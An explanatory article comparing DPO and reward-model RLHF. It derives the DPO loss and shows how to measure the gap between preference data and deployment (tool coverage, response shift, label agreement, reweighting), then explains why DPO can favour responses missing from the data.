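# Choosing between DPO and Reward-Model RLHF by How Well Preference Data Matches Deployment

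## How DPO and reward-model RLHF learn from the same preferences

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. Developers then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions or operate software. In part of post-training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same input and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones.

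Developers have two common ways to train a language model using such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. The language model then writes responses and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs. In both methods, researchers call the language model the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response.

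### The usual order of post-training

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses, followed by preference training. In *What Broke &amp; Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) adds a third kind of training, in which a program such as a unit test checks whether the output is right.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces several changes in how developers combine these methods. In 2022 and 2023, developers followed the pattern set by InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, which was SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards. In 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the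 centre of the recipe, and in 2026 some developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one. DPO and reinforcement learning are therefore often successive stages of one recipe, and a developer choosing between them may end up using both.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of one input, a chosen response and a rejected response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected one advises saying "you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. The pair records which response was preferred but not by how much, and it contains no information about any other response.

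Which model wrote the two responses matters a good deal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes a standard procedure in which the SFT model writes both responses and people compare them. Those pairs show the kind of thing the model tends to write. But collecting new comparisons is expensive, and many projects reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. When the original SFT model is unavailable, the paper recommends first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to bring the starting model closer to the data, so mismatch between data and model was already a known problem when DPO was introduced. Most modern DPO relies on labels from a strong model rather than from people, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training.

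To learn from pairs, both methods need a rule connecting comparisons to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response y to an input x has some hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Because only differences count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given input leaves these probabilities unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

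The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification because it implies that preferences run in a consistent order, which a group's preferences may not. Zeng and colleagues imagine three judges who rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them 3, 1, 2; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Each judge is consistent, but by two votes to one, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that cycle. DPO and reward-model RLHF both use Bradley–Terry in their standard forms, so this limitation is not a reason to choose one over the other.

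### Training a scorer, then training against it

In reward-model RLHF the scorer usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top, so that it outputs a single number where it used to output a distribution over tokens. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The reward model's loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Training the reward model is ordinary classification, with a loss that is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Once trained, the model can score any response to any input, including responses unlike anything in the training data, but those scores may not be reliable.

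The second stage trains the policy π to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with each y sampled from π

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

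Reward-model RLHF uses reinforcement learning because its objective depends on responses sampled from the policy being trained. The older of the two common algorithms is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO compares these estimates with the reward the response actually received to compute each token's advantage, which measures how much better the token did than expected. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. To keep any one update from damaging the model, PPO clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability. With a clipping width of 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by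 20% in a round, raising it further doesn't improve the objective.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four score the same, the group contains no information about which to favour. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but it usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

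### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective and solves it on paper. Take any reward function r and ask which policy maximises the objective. Dividing through by β and gathering terms turns the problem into one of minimising the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so that distribution must be the answer:

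π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with reward. When β is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible responses to compute this sum in practice, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

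The way out is to read the equation backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. Z(x) depends on the input and not on the response, so the term β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the policy under training, π_θ, and taking the negative log gives the DPO loss:

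−log σ( β · log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the separate model's score replaced by the implicit reward. The implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. Training the policy on this loss fits a reward function and its corresponding policy in the same step.

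Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen response in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −1. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability the reference model gave it, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is σ(0.3), or 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.554. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the margin is 0, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss has therefore fallen a little, but the pair still contributes to the gradient. DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability the policy still gives to the wrong order, here 0.426, so pairs the policy ranks wrongly get more weight than pairs it already ranks correctly.

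The DPO loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.554, even though the policy is now less likely to produce the chosen response than before training. Lambert reports this drift in a training run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the chosen response's probability could still fall. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the preference pair doesn't determine which ones.

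### In what sense the two are equivalent

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as RLHF, and the derivation bears them out under its assumptions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a careful version of the claim. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and both methods optimise exactly, they share the same solutions, however much or little data there is. (With a reference model in the objective, the proof also needs the best policy to be one the network can represent.)

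Real models break these assumptions, which can favour either method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) first compares the methods with unlimited data. When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. When the policy is capable but the reward model is too weak, the advantage reverses, because RLHF optimises the policy against a faulty score. For limited data, the paper constructs a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n for n samples, while a reward learner designed to look for a few relevant features reduces its error to roughly k log d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is 1,000/n against about 69/n, constants aside. The example favours RLHF, since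 an ordinary reward network isn't designed to look for a few relevant features, but it shows that fitting a score and fitting a policy can need very different amounts of data.

The starting model also matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, which may not be enough to rank the responses correctly. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 5 in log-probability. With β at 0.1 and a true reward difference of 0.3, the optimal policy narrows that gap by 3, to 2, which leaves the rejected response more than seven times as likely. Yang and colleagues treat this as a fault of DPO, because its loss can fall while the policy still assigns the wrong answer a higher probability. They grant that RLHF has the same optimum, but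 there they regard it as the proper trade-off between reward and KL penalty. It seems fairer to read the result as a warning about poor starting models under either method.

Experiments have not settled which method works better in general. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a later comparison on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF in which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the PPO model's output better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Lambert reviews several controlled studies of this kind and puts DPO slightly behind. However, average results on familiar benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in a deployment very different from the training pairs.

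Which responses each method trains on matters more for such a deployment. Standard DPO is an offline method, so it trains on a fixed file and generates no responses. For example, the file might contain customer-service pairs in which courteous replies beat curt ones, while the deployed model can also call a refund tool. If no response in the file contains a tool call, the DPO loss has no term for one. The probability of calling the tool will still change during training, but only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of other text.

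RLHF is an online method. Its second stage needs only prompts, not labelled responses, so developers can include prompts from the deployment itself. If the policy sometimes calls the refund tool, the reward model scores the result, and training makes the call more or less frequent depending on the score. But the reward model learned from the same file of courteous and curt replies, so its score for a tool call is an extrapolation and may be wrong. RLHF therefore gives the policy feedback on tool calls that DPO does not, but the quality of that feedback is unknown. Online DPO falls between the two methods. The current policy generates new pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and training applies the DPO loss to them.

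It is puzzling that fresh sampling helps, because, as Swamy and colleagues observe, a policy's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer, and passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information. Their summarisation experiments best support the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A modest amount of data may therefore be enough to train a decent reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy whose responses score well. If so, the benefit of the reward model depends on the task and on whether the model is still accurate for the responses the policy now writes.

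### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

Much recent work on agents, models that take actions over many steps, uses reinforcement learning without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score, for example by running unit tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. The training loop is otherwise the same as in RLHF. *PaperGym* (2026), a study of research-plan generation, describes RLVR as the dominant post-training approach for reasoning. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, notes that developers usually use PPO with learned rewards and GRPO with verifiable ones, though both algorithms work with both kinds.

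A typical scheme, which Zeng and colleagues quote from a reproduction of DeepSeek R1, gives 1 point for the correct format and −1 otherwise, then 2 points for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one the program cannot read. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the language model's training data allowed an unambiguous check, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose noise might have overwhelmed the training signal. Lambert reports that many developers also switch off the KL penalty in this setting. But a program checks only what its author wrote into it. DeepSeek R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, solved problems but mixed languages in its text, and the developers of R1 added later stages of supervised and preference training to fix this.

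Some systems fall between the categories. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent whose GRPO stage gets its reward from language models acting as judges. A fast judge grades every sample and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. The judges score finished outcomes, as a program would, but they can make the same kinds of mistakes as a reward model.

A study that compares DPO on stored pairs with GRPO on unit tests changes both the source of the responses and the source of the reward. If GRPO wins, the advantage may come from fresh sampling or from a reliable reward. A team whose only reward would be a model fitted to its preference data can count on fresh sampling but not on a reliable reward.

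Suppose a team has a set of preference pairs and plans a deployment with its own inputs, tools and typical outputs. It can train on the pairs directly with DPO, fit a reward model to them and use it to score sampled outputs during RL, or do one after the other, perhaps with a verifiable reward where the task allows one. The team needs to know which option will produce the best model for that deployment, given the pairs it has.

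## Measuring the gap between preference data and deployment

A team can measure much of the mismatch between its preference pairs and its deployment before training. Suppose a travel company wants a support agent and has 10,000 preference pairs, 500 of which involve tools such as a booking lookup or a refund. In its pilot, 60% of the agent's work involves tools, compared with 5% of the pairs. The pairs may also differ from the pilot in ways that counting tool use doesn't reveal, and those differences need different fixes.

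### Four kinds of mismatch

The probability of a particular labelled pair is a product of several factors. In slightly shortened form, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gives it as

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = μ(x) · π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) · p*(c | x, y₁, y₂)

Here μ is the distribution of prompts, π is the model that writes both responses, and p* is the probability of the label c, which records the preferred response. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) built tests for prompt shift, a change in the prompts, and response shift, a change in the responses to the same prompts. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. For response shift, they kept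 the prompts of a chat dataset and had a different model write new responses.

For an agent, it helps to divide x into the initial input and the history that follows. Before the model's first action, x contains the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool schemas, which describe each tool's name, purpose and arguments. In later turns, x also contains everything that has happened since, including the model's own calls and their results. The model's earlier actions partly determine this history, so it can be unfamiliar even when the opening request is not. The things to check are therefore inputs, histories, responses and labels.

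The travel company's preference pairs may come from a chat product without a refund tool, or stop after one reply while real conversations run to ten turns. Another company's model may have written the responses. The raters may also have picked the more pleasing reply, while the company wants to know whether the booking went through.

Real datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on others with different prompts, response styles and labelling rules. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset did not guarantee high accuracy on the others. A held-out split of the travel company's file has the same weakness, because it would contain the same 5% share of tool pairs, judged by the same raters.

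### Inputs and histories

The simplest check on inputs is to count tool calls in the deployment logs:

tool coverage = (logged calls whose tool appears in the pairs) / (all logged calls)

If refunds make up 30% of the agent's calls and no preference pair contains a refund, the pairs cover at most 70% of its calls. Counting calls is better than counting tools, because the pairs may include nine tools out of ten and still lack the one the agent uses most. The tool schemas should match too, since a refund tool that now requires a reason code needs a different call from the one in older pairs.

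Comparing the system prompt in the preference data with the deployed one is also worthwhile and takes minutes. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks with simulated users and working tools. In deployment, the system prompt included a planning guide that grouped the tools into phases and listed rules for using them. Tang's first preference pairs omitted this guide, and DPO lowered the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. After Tang rebuilt the pairs with the deployed prompt, DPO raised the average from 0.338 to 0.355. Tang also credits a filter that removed pairs with incorrect actions, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

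To compare the text of the requests, a team can train a classifier to tell dataset inputs from logged ones, then test it on inputs it has not seen. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen logged input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen dataset input. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly. But a weak classifier may miss a real difference, and a strong one may rely on something trivial, such as a date stamp, so it helps to read the inputs that the classifier scores as most typical of each side.

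Even ordinary chat traffic shifts substantially. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. It uses MAUVE, which compares how two sets of text spread over clusters of similar content and scores them from near 0 (very different) to near 1 (similar). Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different user groups averaged 0.61, those from different periods 0.54 and those from different regions 0.05. Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, barely reflected these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pre-training had included such varied text that the models assigned few of the prompts a low probability.

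To measure how much the shifts hurt performance, they also fine-tuned models on mismatched prompts and compared their responses with those of models fine-tuned on data from the target setting. The mismatched models lost about 44% of comparisons across time and 87% across user groups, even though the user groups showed the smallest shift. The design may explain part of this contrast, because in the time comparison the better-matched model's training data also covered the earlier months. The models were also trained by imitation rather than on preferences. Still, the result is a good reason not to use an AUC or MAUVE score to predict how much a shift will hurt performance.

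For histories, the comparison has to cover every point at which the agent chooses its next message or call. A few fields can summarise each point: the last tool used, whether it returned an error, what the agent knows so far and what the user still wants. Tang uses a similar summary to match moments in failed and successful trajectories, which are full records of an episode's messages, calls and results. A team could use such a summary to calculate the share of deployed decision points that have a counterpart in the preference pairs. That share may vary widely between domains. Tang also recorded which tool calls followed which in successful trajectories. The cross-validated recall of these records was 90% in retail, which had 226 successes, and 12% in banking, which had 22. In telecom, about half of the episodes used up their 50 steps before the agent took any action. Tang's pairs, which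 are built from points where a good and a bad action diverge, gave no direct signal about those episodes.

### Responses

To see whether the responses in the pairs resemble the policy's own, a team can score both under the current policy. The average log-probability per token of a response with T tokens is

ℓ(y | x) = (1/T) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and its perplexity is exp(−ℓ). A value of −0.8 means little without a comparison, so the team also needs responses that the policy has sampled for the same inputs. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, which keeps a response only if its perplexity is below, for example, the 95th percentile of the policy's own samples. By construction, 5% of those samples would fail. If 40% of the dataset's responses fail, they probably came from a model with quite different habits.

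Dividing by length is necessary. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small constant. But a 500-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹, so no single constant works for both short and long responses.

Averaging log-probabilities over a message can also hide an important token that the policy is very unlikely to produce. Suppose a message has 99 tokens with a log-probability of −0.3 and one, the name of a tool, with −12. The average is an unremarkable −0.42, but the policy would choose that tool only about six times in a million. *OptProver* (2026), a system for formal theorem proving, computes perplexity for each token and gives high-perplexity tokens less weight in the DPO loss, because they are typically noise or far from what the reference model writes. A support agent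 may need more weight on such tokens, since the improbable token could be the refund call that the company wants to teach.

Log-probabilities show whether the policy could have written the dataset's responses, but not whether the dataset covers the responses the policy writes. All 9,500 text-only pairs could have high log-probabilities even if the policy answers a third of logged requests with tool calls, which no pair contains. To check coverage, the team can sample the policy's responses to logged inputs, sort them by type (text reply, clarifying question, refusal, each kind of tool call) and count how many belong to types found in the pairs. Coverage gaps matter most for DPO. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulation that DPO and PPO behaved similarly when the pairs followed the model's own output distribution and diverged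 when they did not.

### Labels

A preference file records what raters chose and usually not why. The team can hide the labels on a couple of hundred old pairs and have people judge them again by the deployment's standard, which for the travel company might be whether the reply brings the booking closer to completion. Suppose the old and new judgments agree on 70% of pairs. Coin flips would agree on 50%, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

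κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The baseline for comparison is the κ between two people who apply the new standard to the same pairs. If they reach 0.8 with each other but only 0.4 with the old labels, the old raters were applying a different standard. If they reach only 0.4 with each other, the new standard is too vague to use as a test.

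An independent reward model can screen far more pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to re-score five widely used DPO datasets and found potentially mislabelled pairs. However, a reward model trained on chat preferences may share the old raters' bias toward pleasing replies, in which case it would confirm the labels that most need changing.

Labels can become misleading even if nobody's preferences change. The person who writes a prompt often also judges the responses, so what people ask is tied to what they value. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this with a parameter ρ, the probability that the type of a prompt matches its author's objective. When ρ is close to 1, users with one objective almost never judge responses to prompts typical of users with another. If business travellers wrote most of the travel company's refund requests and liked terse answers,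 the pairs contain little evidence of what families want.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the main reason to make DPO robust should be uncertainty about preferences, because more data will not remove it. Noise in prompts and responses, by contrast, should shrink as data accumulate and iterative methods replace old pairs. This reasoning is reasonable for a chatbot whose developers keep collecting data from its users. It doesn't apply to the travel company, because tool pairs would still make up 5% of its data if it collected ten times as much from the same source.

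### Reweighting the pairs

Once a team has measured a gap in the inputs, it can give under-represented pairs more weight. Importance weighting multiplies each pair's loss by its kind's share of deployment divided by its kind's share of the data. For the travel company, a tool pair gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 and any other pair gets 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42. The weighted data then has the same mix of tool and non-tool work as deployment.

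The cost is precision. The standard measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The weights sum to 500 × 12 + 9,500 × 0.42, or about 10,000. Their squares sum to about 73,684, so n_eff is 10,000² / 73,684, or about 1,357. Estimates from the weighted file are roughly as noisy as estimates from 1,357 pairs with the deployment mix. All the information about tools still comes from 500 pairs. If those pairs contain only booking lookups, the 60% of total weight assigned to tools all goes to lookups, and refunds are still missing.

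Weighting also assumes that the team knows the deployment mix. When it doesn't, distributionally robust versions of DPO offer an alternative: they minimise the worst loss over every distribution within some distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does this for shifts in prompts:

minimise over π the maximum of L_DPO(π, D), over all D with d_TV(D, D_train) ≤ ρ

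The total variation distance d_TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and ρ is now the largest distance allowed. If we count only tool and non-tool work, the travel company's distance is ½ · (0.55 + 0.55) = 0.55. A set wide enough to include the company's deployment also includes many deployments the company will never face, and the method optimizes for the worst one in the set. A company with logs is probably better off weighting its preference data to match the mix it has measured.

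Other versions allow for other shifts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for changes in the preference distribution as a whole. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, set separate limits for changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts and in the labels. With all three changes at once, a half-billion-parameter model trained with their method ranked 85.3% of pairs correctly, against 82.6% for ordinary DPO. But they hold the response pairs fixed, so the method doesn't allow for response shift. They also test it on a dataset of emotional text and simulate prompt shift by swapping in synonyms. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) likewise tests GPT-2 on emotion data, changing the balance between rewards for anger and fear. None of these tests involves a shift nearly as large as adding a refund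 tool would cause.

### Why weighting fails on whole trajectories

The weights of 12 and 0.42 depend on only two categories. Correcting for response shift is much harder because the weight is the ratio of two models' probabilities for an entire response, which is a product with one factor per token. If the current policy gives every token a probability 1% higher than the model that wrote the data did, a trajectory with 2,000 model-written tokens gets a weight of 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁸. If every probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

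The method still fails with real ratios, which go up and down. Suppose the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 2,000 tokens, the log of the weight has a standard deviation of about 4.5. A trajectory whose log-weight is two standard deviations above average then has more than 7,000 times the weight of an average one, so a handful of trajectories dominate training.

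Even a slightly outdated copy of the same model can cause this. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using responses from a version of itself up to ten updates old. Although they capped the weights at 8, the effective sample size collapsed, and then the KL divergence between the two versions spiked and accuracy fell sharply.

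Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to preference pairs. As the policy moves away from the SFT model that wrote the pairs, they refit the reward model with the weights

w = π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) / ( π_SFT(y⁺ | x) · π_SFT(y⁻ | x) )

To limit the variance, they raise the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn even 4 × 10⁸ into 1.02 and probably leaves little of the correction. Their full method did improve summarisation, but most of the gain may have come from moving the KL penalty's reference to the newer policy. In a single-run comparison, that change raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% without any reweighting, while the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three. Computing the weights also requires the probabilities that the original model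 assigned to its responses, which a team using public pairs usually cannot obtain.

### Labelling a sample from deployment

The most direct test is to collect a few hundred new pairs that resemble deployment and see which scorers' choices match human judgments. The team runs the current policy, and preferably another checkpoint or two, on logged tasks with the deployed tools and system prompt. It pairs trajectories from the same task and has people mark the better one by the deployment's standard. Each scorer then chooses the better trajectory in the same pairs. The scorers include the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, an explicit reward model, a language model judge and a trivial rule such as preferring the shorter trajectory.

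Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is a good template. It pairs tool-use trajectories that start from the same task and tools. The pairs fall into four slices: refusing unsafe requests, coping with irrelevant or unavailable tools, complex planning, and recovering from errors. Two annotators independently judged between 51 and 80 pairs per slice, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. Wang and colleagues also controlled for length and format so that a scorer could not succeed by relying on them.

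A deployment sample should contain a different mix of cases from the benchmark. Wang and colleagues discard pairs that remain ambiguous after review, and about 30% of their trajectories contain deliberately introduced faults. Both choices make sense for a benchmark, but a team estimating real accuracy should keep ambiguous cases and naturally occurring mistakes. If it oversamples a rare type of case, it should reweight the results to match the deployment mix.

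Measuring accuracy on each slice matters because a single average depends heavily on the mix of pairs. Suppose a scorer ranks 80% of the travel company's text-only pairs correctly and 55% of its tool pairs. It would score 79% on a held-out split of the original file but 65% on a sample with 60% tool work.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √( p(1 − p) / n ). With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, that is about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 60% to 70%, enough to distinguish the scorer from a coin flip. At the same accuracy, a slice of 60 refund pairs has a standard error of about 6.2 points, so only large differences will be detectable.

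Two scorers are easier to compare when tested on the same pairs, because the pairs that both rank correctly or both rank wrongly cancel out. If one scorer alone is right on 36 of the 300 pairs and the other alone is right on 24, the difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6, so the lead could still be chance. These formulas also assume independent pairs, and twenty pairs from one customer's conversation provide less information than twenty from different customers.

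### What the measurements miss

Logs record the tasks people bring to the current agent and the situations its actions lead to. Training changes the agent, which then makes different calls and produces different histories, so a close match between preference data and deployment before training may not last. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends continued monitoring during online training and after release. It suggests tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements among verifiers, and outputs that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

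Logs also contain no calls to tools that do not yet exist, so tool coverage can be 100% the day before the travel company adds a visa-application tool. A partial substitute is to refit the scorer without any pairs that involve one existing tool, then test it on labelled pairs that do. Repeating this for several tools gives a rough range for accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The range is probably optimistic, because a booking lookup and a booking change are more like each other than either is like a visa application.

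## Why missing responses hurt DPO more

DPO's loss has no term for a response that is missing from the preference pairs. In RLHF, the reward model scores such a response whenever the policy generates it during training, and the KL penalty discourages large increases in its probability.

### An example with three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of the difference. A model has three possible responses to a single prompt. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives the first response probability a and the second probability b, the reference terms cancel and the DPO loss is

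log( 1 + (b / a)^β )

The loss falls to zero when b is zero, whatever the value of a:

| Policy | First | Second | Third (unseen) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy PPO produces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last policy writes the unseen response 90% of the time, yet its DPO loss is the same as the good policy's. The KL-penalised objective separates the two policies, because giving the unseen response a probability of 0.9 adds a log(0.9 / 0) term that makes the KL penalty infinite. The objective's best policy rescales the reference probabilities, so it gives the unseen response 0 · exp(r / β) = 0 for any finite reward.

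Xu and colleagues prove that any policy that exactly optimises a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss. So if that reward model overrates an unseen response, one of DPO's solutions makes that response too likely. They also prove that the DPO loss has other minimisers, which the KL-penalised objective excludes.

They also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

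### Coverage and the KL penalty

In the three-response example the first response always wins, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume a bounded true reward and still find a gap between the methods. Their analysis depends on coverage, and they take the responses in the pairs to be samples from the reference model. Global coverage means that some constant C_glo satisfies

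π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo, for every policy π, prompt x and response y

For every possible response, some policy always produces it, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1 / C_glo. This is a severe requirement for a language model, since the 500-token response in the previous section would require a C_glo of about 10¹¹¹.

Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. Its constant, C_ε, is never larger than C_glo and can be far smaller.

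Song and colleagues prove that when global coverage fails, a policy can score minus infinity on the true objective, reward minus KL penalty, even if DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct on responses from the reference model. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model writes only the first two, and their implicit rewards are both 0.05 too low. With β at 0.1, the policy gives each of them exp(−0.05 / 0.1), or 61%, of its ideal probability. The other 39% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. More pairs of the first two responses would not reveal the problem, because DPO uses only the difference between their implicit rewards, and the equal errors cancel.

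RLHF has a limit that DPO lacks. If every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, the optimised policy satisfies

KL( π_rlhf ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R′ / β

The optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference model is r / β − log Z, and log Z is at least the reference model's average reward divided by β. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most its gain in average reward divided by β. That gain cannot exceed 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′ / β, which is 20 when R′ is 1 and β is 0.1.

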